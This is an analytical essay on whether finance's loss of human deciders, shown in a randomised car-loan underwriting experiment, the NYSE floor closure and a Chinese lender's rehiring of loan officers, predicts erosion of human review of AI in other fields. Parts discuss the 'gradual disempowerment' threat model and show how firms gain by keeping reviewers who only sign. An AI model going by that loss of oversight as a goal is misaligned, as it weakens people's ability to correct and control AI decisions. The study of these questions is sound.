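# Does finance's loss of human deciders predict what AI will do to human review in medicine, courts, government and war?

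## The prediction drawn from finance, and what it depends on

Human review means that a person makes a decision, or checks one that a machine has proposed, before it takes effect. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, banks and armies rely on it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious spot, a judge sets bail after seeing a computed risk score, and an officer approves a target that a program selected from surveillance data.

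Parts of finance have gone further and removed the human decider. In much consumer lending, a credit score calculated from the applicant's records replaced the loan officer's judgement, and on the large exchanges computers match the orders that traders once matched by shouting across a floor. No law required either change. The usual explanation is that firms that kept people in these jobs earned less than rivals that automated them, because human decisions cost more, took longer and were often worse.

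Several writers on AI expect the same loss of human deciders wherever machines come to outperform people. In its strongest form, the prediction is that once a machine decides better, faster and more cheaply than a person, an organisation that insists on a person loses customers and capital, or battles in war, to rivals that do not. Human review then disappears even if nobody is reckless or wants the change, because managers can regret it and make it anyway. A law requiring human review can at most delay this.

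### Why firms would give up review

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this prediction in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers much more than human review. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human work and thought, and that steady progress in AI could end this dependence without any machine seizing power. In a single paragraph on firms, they expect that AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, and that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

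Their account includes other pressures toward the same outcome. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and AI systems carry few equivalent costs. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. This makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling, because the people who might have become good enough to check the machine never get the training.

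Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to decide better and faster, and cite two general books on AI and business. They also predict that firms with strict oversight will fall behind, but they cite no source for this and offer no data on firms that kept their reviewers and lost. They mention finance only in passing, as one place where algorithms already make some choices and as a future market too fast for human traders. Their claim is therefore a forecast based on incentives, and the history of lending and trading is the closest thing to a past test of it.

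*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes much the same forecast, that firms that keep human managers will risk "immediate economic disadvantage". It adds that once machines set the pace of business, a firm needs more machines just to keep up. Critch and Russell, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describe how this could spread from firm to firm. A company that has automated its decisions closes deals fastest with other automated companies, so it has reason to avoid suppliers whose contracts wait for a human signature.

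Company law might not prevent companies from removing human review. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that directors may trust human or algorithmic subordinates if they have good-faith reasons to do so. If a tax program outperforms tax specialists, the directors could meet their duties without paying a specialist to check it. On this view, human oversight lasts as long as people remain at least competitive at the task, "including the task of monitoring itself".

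The short form of the prediction leaves out that last condition, which is important. A person who decides less well than the machine can still be worth a salary by catching some of its costly mistakes, if the two tend to err in different cases. The prediction therefore requires the machine alone to outperform not just people but also the machine with a person checking it, after counting the cost of the checking.

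The forecast also assumes uninterrupted technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while people still caught expensive errors, firms would have a reason to keep paying them to do so.

### From firms to states and culture

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why states would follow. The first is rivalry, because a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to one that hands more power to AI. The second is administrative efficiency, since machines work around the clock, apply a policy consistently and may in the long run cost less than officials. The third is control. An AI system, if its masters control it, takes no bribes, builds no power base of its own and does not refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

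Only rivalry between states resembles what happened in finance. In both, organisations lose customers, capital, staff or battles because rivals decide better, faster or more cheaply. A tax office has no such rival. The pressure on it to be efficient comes through its budget, when a ministry or parliament wants the same work for less money. That pressure can be severe, but it rewards cheap decisions whether or not they are good, and a funder can choose to relax it. Even without a rival or a tight budget, a ruler who wants control and fears disobedient officials might prefer machines that decide slightly worse. But citizens who value an official's power to refuse have a reason to keep human officials, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves count that power among the things that tie states to human interests.

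They discuss courts only briefly. They call it conceivable that AI will draft legislation, interpret law and even decide cases, and they warn that law could become alien to the people who live under it. But they don't identify a rival that would take business from the courts. They make no argument about hospitals in the main text, although their general claim covers "almost all societal functions".

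The mechanism is different again in culture. AI can supply more affection, tutoring and made-to-order entertainment than people can, and as more conversation passes through AI, people who don't use it lose touch with others. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. The pressure they describe affects individuals choosing what to read and whom to talk to, and is only loosely related to whether an organisation keeps a person to approve its decisions.

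They link these separate arguments by claiming that each system weakens the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profit on lobbying and advertising, and a state that might have restrained them has its own reasons to automate. They cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), political scientists who hold that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". The argument depends on competition. Where it is absent, something else must drive automation, such as budgets or the wish for control, and those forces have different limits.

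Kulveit and colleagues list laws requiring human oversight among the possible remedies, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more economic value such laws give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them, so companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that keep such laws may also fall behind those that do not. This is plausible where review is expensive, as the argument assumes. But if checking costs little, or wins acceptance that the organisation needs, there is not much to gain from evading the law.

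### Review by choice, by law and in name only

Finance lost voluntary human review, in which a person checked or made the decision because the firm chose to have one do so. Mandated human review is required by a law, a regulator or a binding contract. The history of lending and trading gives little direct evidence about mandates, because no mandate protected the jobs that were lost. Both voluntary and mandated review can become nominal, meaning that a person signs the decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it.

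European law has two well-known mandates for human involvement. One is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The article therefore does not require a human to make every decision. And because it covers only decisions based *solely* on automation, a company has an incentive to add a person who only appears to decide.

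The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) presents an objection from Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), that a company could justify automation as "necessary" by pointing to its own business model and how it designed its service. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states in March 2026 appeared to drop the change. The member states approved their position on the GDPR in October, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had yet to adopt one. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

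The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt. Most of the article concerns what the overseer is able to do. It forbids the user to act without human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must first separately confirm the match. Even then, EU or national law can waive the need for the second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

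According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III includes recruitment, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, law enforcement and the administration of justice, while medical devices fall under the later date. Lawmakers postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were running late. A system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems that public authorities use. Because Annex III covers credit scoring, the business from which the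 prediction was drawn will itself come under a mandate in Europe.

### How the reviewer can stay while the review goes

Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Researchers have long documented the bias in aviation, medicine, the military, hiring and public administration.

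Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the warning will achieve much. It binds the company that makes the system, but reviewers' over-reliance stems partly from how the organisation using the system motivates them and arranges their work. The warning is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, argues in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all, when reviewers often cannot see how a model reached its result and may misjudge it.

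This can happen even to reviewers who are not lazy. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe how trust grows through many uneventful uses while severe failures stay too rare to correct it. They call the gap between how far people rely on a system and how far they have grounds to rely on it "calibration debt", and they cite experiments in which the machine's explanations did not reliably close it. Their paper is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common the problem is, but the temptation to rely too much on AI is easy to recognise. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) relays a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

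Automation bias can affect a reviewer who is able to catch the error, but automation can also slowly take away that ability. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described this process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching because their attention fades within about half an hour when little happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades because the machine now does the work that kept operators in practice. Operators therefore have to step in when they are out of practice and conditions are already abnormal.

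Bainbridge also argued that if engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, the person reviewing it can't confirm in real time that it is deciding correctly. The reviewer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, even though they are the systems where it looks least necessary.

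Because of both effects, the number of reviewers is a poor test of the prediction. An organisation can keep all its reviewers and still leave the decisions to the machine. Better evidence is how often reviewers change the machine's decisions, how long they have for each case, and whether their changes improve the results.

### What finance has that other fields may lack

Finance has a clear outcome measure, a number used later to judge whether a decision was good. For a loan, it is profit. The lender that approved the loan also bears the loss, so it has a strong reason to check how the loan turned out. Errors show up fairly quickly, within minutes for a bad trade and over months or years for a bad loan. A borrower facing a three-day wait at one lender can easily apply to another that answers at once. Lenders also have many competitors, and investors who compare their returns.

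Profit and quick feedback let a firm see that the machine decides better. Because of exit and competition, the firm suffers if it knows this and does nothing. A firm without a usable measure could go on believing in its loan officers for years. Even a firm that knew the machine was better could keep them if there were no exit.

Those who doubt that other fields will follow finance point to three differences. Outcomes in other fields are often ambiguous, and courts have no equivalent of profit and loss to show whether a sentence was just. Some decisions also need legitimacy, which means that the people bound by them, including those who lose, accept them as rightful. Finally, many public bodies face little or no competition.

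None of these is a complete defence. When quality is ambiguous, a court that cannot show that a program judges better cannot easily show that its judges do either, and the cheaper option then has an advantage. What people accept as legitimate can change with habit, and borrowers now live with refusals that no person made. Weak competition does not protect a field from budget cuts. How much protection each field has must be judged from its own record.

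### Putting a price on review

Cases as different as a car loan and an air strike need a common form of accounting. A simple one sets out what human review costs the organisation that decides, per decision:

N = c + t + s·h − p

- *N* is the net cost of review.
- *c* is the cost of the staff who do it.
- *t* is the cost of the delay it causes.
- *h* is the expected extra loss when humans change the machine's decision, averaged over all the decisions they review. It is negative if their changes improve matters.
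- *s* is the share of *h* that the organisation itself bears, from 0 to 1.
- *p* is the liability and lost acceptance that review avoids, such as fines, lawsuits, and customers or citizens who would reject a decision no human had made.

This is a way to compare cases, not a published result, and nobody has measured all its terms in any field. Sometimes one term can be estimated, as in an experiment that compared human underwriters with an automated one on car loans. To avoid counting any loss twice, *h* covers ordinary losses on a decision and *p* covers penalties for having had no reviewer.

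Suppose a review costs €6 in wages and €2 in delay, avoids €1 of liability, and saves €20 on the average decision (*h* = −20). If the organisation bears the whole result, N is 6 + 2 − 20 − 1, or −€13, and it would lose by dropping the reviewers. If it bears only a tenth, N is 6 + 2 − 2 − 1, or +€5. The reviewers are as good as before, but most of what they save now goes to other people, so the organisation has a motive to let them go. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the broader worry that firms keep the gains from automation and pass the risk of rare disasters to everyone else.

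In general, whenever *c* + *t* exceeds *p*, reviewers are worth keeping only if they improve the average decision by more than (*c* + *t* − *p*)/*s*. As *s* shrinks, that threshold rises until reviewers can't meet it. The prediction drawn from finance usually concerns *h*, with machines improving until human changes do more harm than good. But a fall in *s* can also end human review, even if the machine doesn't improve at all.

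The formula also shows why a firm might choose nominal review. If the machine improves until human changes cost €5 on average, and a law imposes a €30 penalty for decisions without a reviewer, the net cost of genuine review is 6 + 2 + 5 − 30, or −€17, so the firm keeps it. But a reviewer who signs everything changes nothing, which makes *h* zero, and might cost only €1 in wages and cause no delay, for a net cost of −€29. If a signature alone is enough to avoid the penalty, the firm does best by keeping a reviewer who only signs. Genuine review becomes the better choice only if inspectors also check how much time and authority the reviewer had.

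A positive N gives an organisation a motive, but the organisation can go a long time without acting on it. A lender with thin margins and quick rivals cannot absorb a cost of €5 a decision for many years, while a court can do so for as long as its funders agree to pay.

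## Car loans: an experiment comparing human and automated underwriters

Few lenders can measure how much money they lose by using human underwriters instead of software, because people and software usually handle different kinds of borrower. From 2013, one of the largest US car lenders sent each application at random either to a person or to a program that made the whole decision itself. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared the resulting loans.

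Most American car loans start at the dealership (Khoei 2025, *When Models Fail*). The buyer chooses a car, and the dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders. At each lender, an underwriter or a program decides whether to offer a loan and on what terms. The lenders in effect bid against each other, and one that asks for too much interest loses the loan.

The lender in the experiment received about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships in 40 states. Each application had a 50% chance of going to the automated underwriter, according to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in 2021. About 140,000 applications became loans.

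The human underwriters worked from written guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The machine was simple by today's standards. Jansen and colleagues explain in the appendix to the published paper that it used a statistical regression to estimate the risk of default from facts such as credit score and income. Because the experiment also compared two pricing methods, some of the machine's advantage may have come from not using tiers.

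### Higher rates and fewer defaults

Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans. The borrowers were risky, and about 23% of all the loans defaulted. The machine's default rate was 6.8% lower than the humans', a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

The machine's loans also had higher interest rates. Rates averaged almost 19%, and Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's were 0.44 percentage points higher than the human underwriters'. The gap was 0.29 points after adjusting for differences in borrowers, cars and loan terms. Lenders normally charge more to people they expect to default, so higher rates usually come with more defaults. The machine's loans had fewer defaults, which suggests that it assessed risk better and did not just charge higher rates.

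The machine and the human underwriters each produced about half of the loans, so the lender does not seem to have raised its profit per loan by turning away everyone except its best customers. The human underwriters offered lower rates, but this did not win the lender noticeably more business.

Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated their future payments and defaults with a model trained on more than 15 years of earlier loans. The result does not depend on those estimates, because the machine's lead in profit was almost as large among the roughly 19,000 loans whose term had ended.

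Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the human underwriters' profits fell while the machine's stayed fairly steady. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off predictions of default tended to be for loans of that kind. Human underwriters might have been expected to do best on difficult applications, because they can use soft information, meaning relevant knowledge that nobody has recorded as data, such as a dealer's explanation of why a buyer changed jobs.

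The appendix also divides borrowers by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income). The table shows how much higher the average profit was for the machine than for the human underwriters, in percentage points of the money invested.

| | High debt-to-income | Medium debt-to-income | Low debt-to-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
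| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The machine outperformed the human underwriters in all nine groups, by the most among borrowers with low scores and heavy debts. If the humans had useful soft information about these borrowers, it did not make up for the underwriters' mistakes.

### Why people did worst just below the 125% limit

The loan-to-value ratio is the loan amount divided by the car's value, so a $20,000 loan on a $16,000 car has a ratio of 125%. Buyers can borrow more than the car is worth because the loan may also cover taxes, fees or an old debt. When a high-risk borrower's ratio was above 125%, the lender required its human underwriters to get an exception and charge the borrower more.

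The rule was sensible, but it gave underwriters a reason to favour certain loans. Indarte (2021), a finance economist at Wharton, reports in a discussion of the paper, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, that the lender paid underwriters an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. If a risky applicant has a ratio of 126%, the underwriter has to quote a high rate, probably loses the loan to another lender, and earns nothing. At 124.9%, the underwriter can quote the ordinary rate and has a good chance of collecting the $41. Any default comes much later, and most of the loss falls on the lender.

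Human-approved loans did cluster just below the limit. The borrowers there had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than nearby loans would predict, according to the 2021 slides by Jansen and colleagues. Human underwriters also charged these borrowers 0.44 points less than the machine charged for similar loans, compared with 0.17 points less on loans just above the limit.

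These loans turned out badly, but not right away. After 12 months, Jansen and colleagues found no clear difference in defaults between human and machine loans near the limit. After 36 months, the machine's default advantage was 8 percentage points larger just below 125% than on nearby loans. In the 2021 slides, its profit advantage was 7.5 points just below the limit, compared with 2.3 on nearby loans. Jansen and colleagues also looked for signs that human-approved loans just below the limit relied on inflated car values, and found none. The human underwriters seem to have chosen the wrong borrowers and charged them too little.

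Indarte suggests the same incentive might explain part of the result for complex loans. If a complicated application gives an underwriter more room to bend the rules, poor results on such loans may reflect the pay scheme rather than a limited ability to weigh many facts. Indarte proposes testing whether human underwriters clustered below the limit more often when the loan was complex.

Whether the human underwriters did worse because of how they were paid or because the cases were too complex for them may not matter much to this lender. It paid them by the contract as part of how it ran human underwriting, and the machine needed no commission. The reason matters more for predicting what AI will do to human review in other fields. If pay was the cause, a lender could recover some of the profit by changing it, and we could infer little from the result about reviewers who earn a salary. Better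 pay would not help if the cases were too complex.

### The net cost of a human decision on one loan

The 10.2% is the machine's gain in profit relative to the human underwriters' profit, not a share of the loan. Jansen and colleagues define profit as the present value of the borrower's payments, which counts later payments for less, plus anything recovered after a default, minus what the lender invested. They then divide this profit by the investment. In their 2021 slides, the human underwriters' profit was 26.4% of the investment over the life of the loan and the machine's was 2.7 percentage points higher, which is 10.2% of 26.4.

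On a loan in which the lender invests $18,000, a human underwriter would earn the lender $4,752 on average and the machine $5,238, a difference of $486. Applying the 10.2% to the $18,000 instead of the $4,752 would give $1,836, nearly four times too much.

The terms of the formula for the net cost of review, N = c + t + s·h − p, are then:

- *c*, the staff cost, is $41. This is too low, because it leaves out the quarterly pay and the cost of supervision. The profit figures do not subtract wages, so adding it does not count anything twice.
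- *t*, the cost of delay, is set at zero for lack of a good figure.
- *h*, the extra loss from human decisions, is $486.
- *s*, the lender's share of that loss, is 1 if it keeps the loan and all the risk.
- *p*, the liability and lost acceptance that a human underwriter avoids, is unknown.

So N is 41 + 0 + 486 − *p*, or $527 − *p*. Using people is profitable only if it saves the lender more than $527 a loan in fines, lawsuits or lost customers. That seems unlikely here, since the buyer deals with the dealer and may never speak to the underwriter. Even in the group where the machine's lead was smallest, 1.8 points, N would be about $360 before subtracting *p*. If each of the roughly 70,000 human-underwritten loans had been for $18,000, the lender would have given up about $34 million in profit, in addition to the underwriters' wages.

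This is the cost of having a person decide *instead of* the machine. The experiment had no third group in which a person checked the machine's decisions, which is how most human review now works. At $41 a loan, such a reviewer would cover their cost by raising profit by just 0.23% of the investment. Some might manage this. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues in which human discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations.

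### How one lender's model puts pressure on the others

One lender's extra $486 a loan comes at the expense of other lenders through adverse selection, in which a lender attracts mostly customers it doesn't want.

Suppose half of all applicants have a 10% chance of default and the other half a 40% chance, and each default costs the lender $5,000. The expected loss is $500 on a safe borrower and $2,000 on a risky one. A lender that cannot tell them apart must charge everyone $1,250 on top of its other costs to break even.

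Now a rival gets a model that can tell safe borrowers from risky ones. It offers the safe borrowers a loan for $1,100 and refuses the risky ones. The safe borrowers switch, and the rival makes $600 on each. The first lender is left with the risky borrowers, collects $1,250 from each and loses $2,000, so it is $750 short on every loan. It can raise its price to $2,000 to stop the losses, but this won't bring back the safe borrowers, because the rival can profitably charge them anything above $500. Although its underwriters are no worse than before, the first lender has to find a better way to judge risk, settle for risky borrowers at high rates, or leave the market.

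A 2019 study by Cornaggia and colleagues, cited in *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition*, found that online lenders took profitable borrowers from established ones. Rejected applicants can also apply to other banks, and *The winner's curse in banking* reports evidence that this worsens the pool of applicants that banks face. Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026) explain that banks worry about this more when there are more banks in a market, and that this worry can push up interest rates.

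The pressure is weaker if every lender can buy the same information. *The winner's curse in banking* discusses widely sold credit scores as one remedy, since they warn all lenders about the same bad risks. Competition also does not always encourage lenders to build better models. Screening technology has a large fixed cost, and the Becker Friedman Institute's *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* argues that lenders in concentrated markets therefore have more reason to invest in it. Strong competition hurts lenders that fall behind, but it may also leave each lender with too few loans to justify investing first.

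Indarte asks whether competition would eventually wipe out the extra profit. It might, if most lenders adopted similar models and then undercut each other. A lender that still judged risk badly would then face the same losses on its risky borrowers and lower prices on the safe ones.

### What the lender's profit leaves out

Part of the lender's gain came from charging borrowers more interest. In the experiment, the unadjusted difference in interest rates was 18.7% versus 19.14%, which on an $18,000 loan over six years adds about $4.50 to the monthly payment, or $325 over the full term. The adjusted gap of 0.29 percentage points adds about $215. These sums can't be subtracted directly from the lender's $486 gain, because that figure discounts later payments and many borrowers repaid early or defaulted. But they are large enough to suggest that a good part of the gain came from borrowers paying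 more.

A rough estimate of the savings from fewer defaults supports the same conclusion. If each default cost the lender $8,000, 1.6 fewer defaults per hundred loans would save $128 a loan, about a quarter of the $486. Much of the rest presumably came from charging more.

Borrowers as a group were not necessarily worse off. Fewer of the machine's borrowers defaulted, and a default can cost someone their car and leave them in debt. But the study did not measure what borrowers gained or lost. The lender had enough reason to use the machine without knowing this, because it could see that the machine was better for its own business.

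The profit figure also omits the roughly 93% of applications that did not lead to a loan from this lender. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are visible for only some of the decisions. If the machine refused someone who would have repaid, its record would not show the mistake, whether the applicant found another lender or went without a car.

### One lender, one kind of loan

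Random assignment makes the experiment unusually strong evidence about the lender that ran it. Indarte would still have liked data on rejected applicants and more detail on how the lender assigned applications, to confirm that the two groups started out alike. The published appendix partly addresses this. It shows that the share of loans underwritten by the machine hardly varied with the racial make-up of the area around the dealership, as one would expect if assignment was random, but this check covers only applications that became loans.

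*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009), an earlier study of another large car lender, estimated without random assignment that automated credit scoring raised profit by about $1,000 a loan. About half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the rest from offering safer borrowers larger or otherwise more generous loans. That figure measures the value of introducing a score, whereas the later lender gained its $486 by removing human underwriters who could already see credit scores. The two lenders are too different to compare closely, but much of the benefit of automation may come from information that a human underwriter can use too.

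Indarte asks whether automated underwriting would do worse on loans that depend more on soft information, such as those to small businesses, but does not answer. Indarte also quotes the saying "You can sleep in your car, but you can't drive your house to work". People who need a car to earn a living will try hard to keep up the payments, so a machine that charges them higher interest may cause fewer defaults than it would with other loans.

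If a regression equation from 2013 could beat experienced underwriters, a modern model might beat them by more. But the equation was based on data from past borrowers, and Khoei points out that the experiment covered only stable economic conditions. Khoei found that when the pandemic made such data less reliable for predicting defaults, automated car loans came to default more often than comparable human-approved ones.

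Khoei also shows that competition has not removed people from car lending. Capital One and Ford Credit automate almost all of their decisions, but people still decided more than half of Nissan Finance's loans, and the automated share across the industry barely changed between 2018 and 2022. One likely reason is that these lenders mostly serve safer borrowers. The loans in Khoei's sample had an average interest rate of 4.5%, compared with almost 19% in the experiment. Jansen and colleagues found little difference between human and automated underwriting on low-risk loans, and Khoei found none before the pandemic among borrowers with fairly high credit scores. A lender with such customers therefore loses little to competitors by keeping its underwriters.

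## Where finance kept its human deciders

Stock trading is even more automated than car lending, yet people still trade on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). None of the other 12 registered US exchanges has human floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Even at NYSE, about 80% of volume was electronic before the pandemic, and the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

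Floor brokers buy and sell for clients such as investment funds. They work alongside designated market makers, who are each assigned particular stocks and must keep the trading of those stocks orderly, especially when the market opens and closes.

### The exchange without its floor

On 23 March 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor contributes. They compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no trading floor, before and after the closure. The pandemic disrupted both markets, so they attribute any extra deterioration in the NYSE stocks to the closure.

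Spreads, the gaps between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell a stock, widened more for the NYSE stocks. Pricing errors also rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management. This effect is modest, but it goes against the prediction that people add nothing once machines are fast enough.

Some human judgement remained during the closure because market makers kept working remotely, but floor brokers could not execute trades and nobody could talk face to face. The experiment therefore compares a market with and without a trading floor, which is narrower than testing whether people trade better than machines.

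The NYSE reopened its floor in stages. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the usual number, returned on 26 May without the market makers, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020). Some market makers followed on 17 June and could run auctions by hand, but they could not accept spoken bids, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020). Brogaard and colleagues compared these stages to study why the floor helps, and concluded that people who meet in person share valuable information that algorithms lack. An example of this soft information is a broker's sense of how easily a large order would sell, based on what other traders say and do. Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some freedom over when and how to trade.

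The reopenings can't fully separate these explanations, because the brokers who returned in May regained both their conversations and a type of order that only they can enter, the "D-Order." *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) examined how D-Orders affect the closing auction, which sets each stock's official price for the day. Ordinary traders had to submit most orders by 3:50 pm, while brokers could enter or change D-Orders for their clients until ten seconds before the 4:00 close.

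Hu and Murphy found that the auction worked better without the floor. In the figures the exchange published at 3:55, the count of matched orders rose from 56% to 84% of the final volume, and the gap between the estimated price and the final price shrank by about 31%. Both changes disappeared after the brokers came back. But an early version of the study by Brogaard and colleagues, excerpted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, reports that the floor helped most around the opening and closing auctions.

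The two studies partly measure different things. Late orders make early estimates less accurate almost by definition, and a client may value the freedom to trade late more than an accurate estimate. But Hu and Murphy also found that, before the pandemic, about two-thirds of the closing auction's price movement on NYSE reversed by the next morning, compared with one-third on Nasdaq. This suggests the floor's closing prices were worse, so the evidence that the floor helps is stronger for trading during the day than for the close.

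### Why other exchanges have no floor

One possible explanation is that an exchange cannot charge for most of the benefit its trading floor provides. During the day, NYSE-listed stocks trade on many exchanges and private venues. If people on the floor make prices more accurate, a trader elsewhere can use those prices without paying NYSE. The exchange would pay the floor's full cost but receive only part of the gain, so it might close the floor even if traders as a group were better off with it.

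However, NYSE earns money from its floor. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought in an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018, because their fees can be more than twice those for ordinary closing orders. NYSE can charge this much because it runs the only closing auction for the stocks it lists. Few other exchanges have an auction valuable enough to support such fees, because most large US companies list on either NYSE or Nasdaq, and Nasdaq runs its auction electronically.

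The fees show that clients will pay for late access to the auction, but clients might pay less for a broker's judgement if anyone could submit a late order. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privilege may partly subsidise the market-making firms, which must keep spreads narrow during the day. Some of these firms also have brokers on the floor. If so, NYSE is using late access, which it can charge for, to support narrow spreads, a benefit it can't charge for.

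The floor may also help NYSE attract listings. The head of Myomo, a medical robotics company, said the human market makers were part of the reason it chose NYSE, according to Quartz. Trading firms such as Virtu Financial must put people on the floor to receive the exchange's payments to market makers. Virtu also trades on electronic exchanges, so its people are on the floor at least partly because NYSE requires them.

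It is harder to tell whether NYSE lost customers because its floor closed, since the pandemic changed so much else. NYSE's share of US stock trading fell by 2.5 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2020, to 21.8%, and SIFMA found that the decline reversed in June. But the share of trading done away from exchanges rose by about four points between the same quarters, and Nasdaq had also lost share by late April.

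### A lender that brought people back

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, replaced its loan officers with an AI system in 2021 and hired new officers in 2023, though no law required it to use people. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their expected losses. It refused so many applicants that the business struggled to grow.

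The AI system now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. Officers also approved larger loans than the AI recommended, at an average interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%.

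Chen and colleagues studied about 18,500 loans from 2024. They estimated that the officers' terms earned slightly more than the AI's would have on 52% of the loans, but earned less on average, by 0.5% of the amount lent, because a few decisions went very badly. Even after extreme values were capped, the worst decision cost 27% of the amount lent, while the best gained 11%. Some of the rare disasters at this lender therefore came from the human reviewers, although human review is often defended as a way to catch a machine's rare disasters.

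The average doesn't show whether hiring the officers was a mistake. To estimate the AI's profit, Chen and colleagues scaled each borrower's actual repayments to the loan size the AI had suggested and applied the AI's interest rate, even where the AI had recommended no loan. This method compares the officers' terms with the AI's, but it doesn't measure what the lender gained from loans that the AI alone would have refused, and the lender had hired the officers to make such loans. The sample also contains only approved loans, so it misses any bad loans that officers stopped. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they assumed that the money for refused loans would have earned the lender's average interest rate elsewhere, but a company that turns away too many customers may not have other borrowers for that money.

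The study is more informative about when officers help. They did better when their written comments contained soft information, such as a borrower's standing with suppliers, an explanation for a lawsuit, or a son's offer to help pay the interest. Such comments were associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of profit on the amount lent, depending on the measure.

Incentives could cancel that gain. Profit was 0.6 to 1.1 points lower when officers had personal connections to the people involved, lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or decided late on a Friday, when they might be trying to reach a weekly target. Limited attention also reduced profit, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on complex applications, such as those from an unfamiliar industry, and by 0.2 to 0.4 points during the busiest hours or just before dinner.

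In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated its officers. Soft information then helped more and most of the incentive problems shrank, but complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about. The car-loan experiment left it unclear whether the underwriters did worse because of their pay or the difficulty of the cases. At this lender both mattered, and improving the incentives did not solve the attention problem. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes that year may have contributed.

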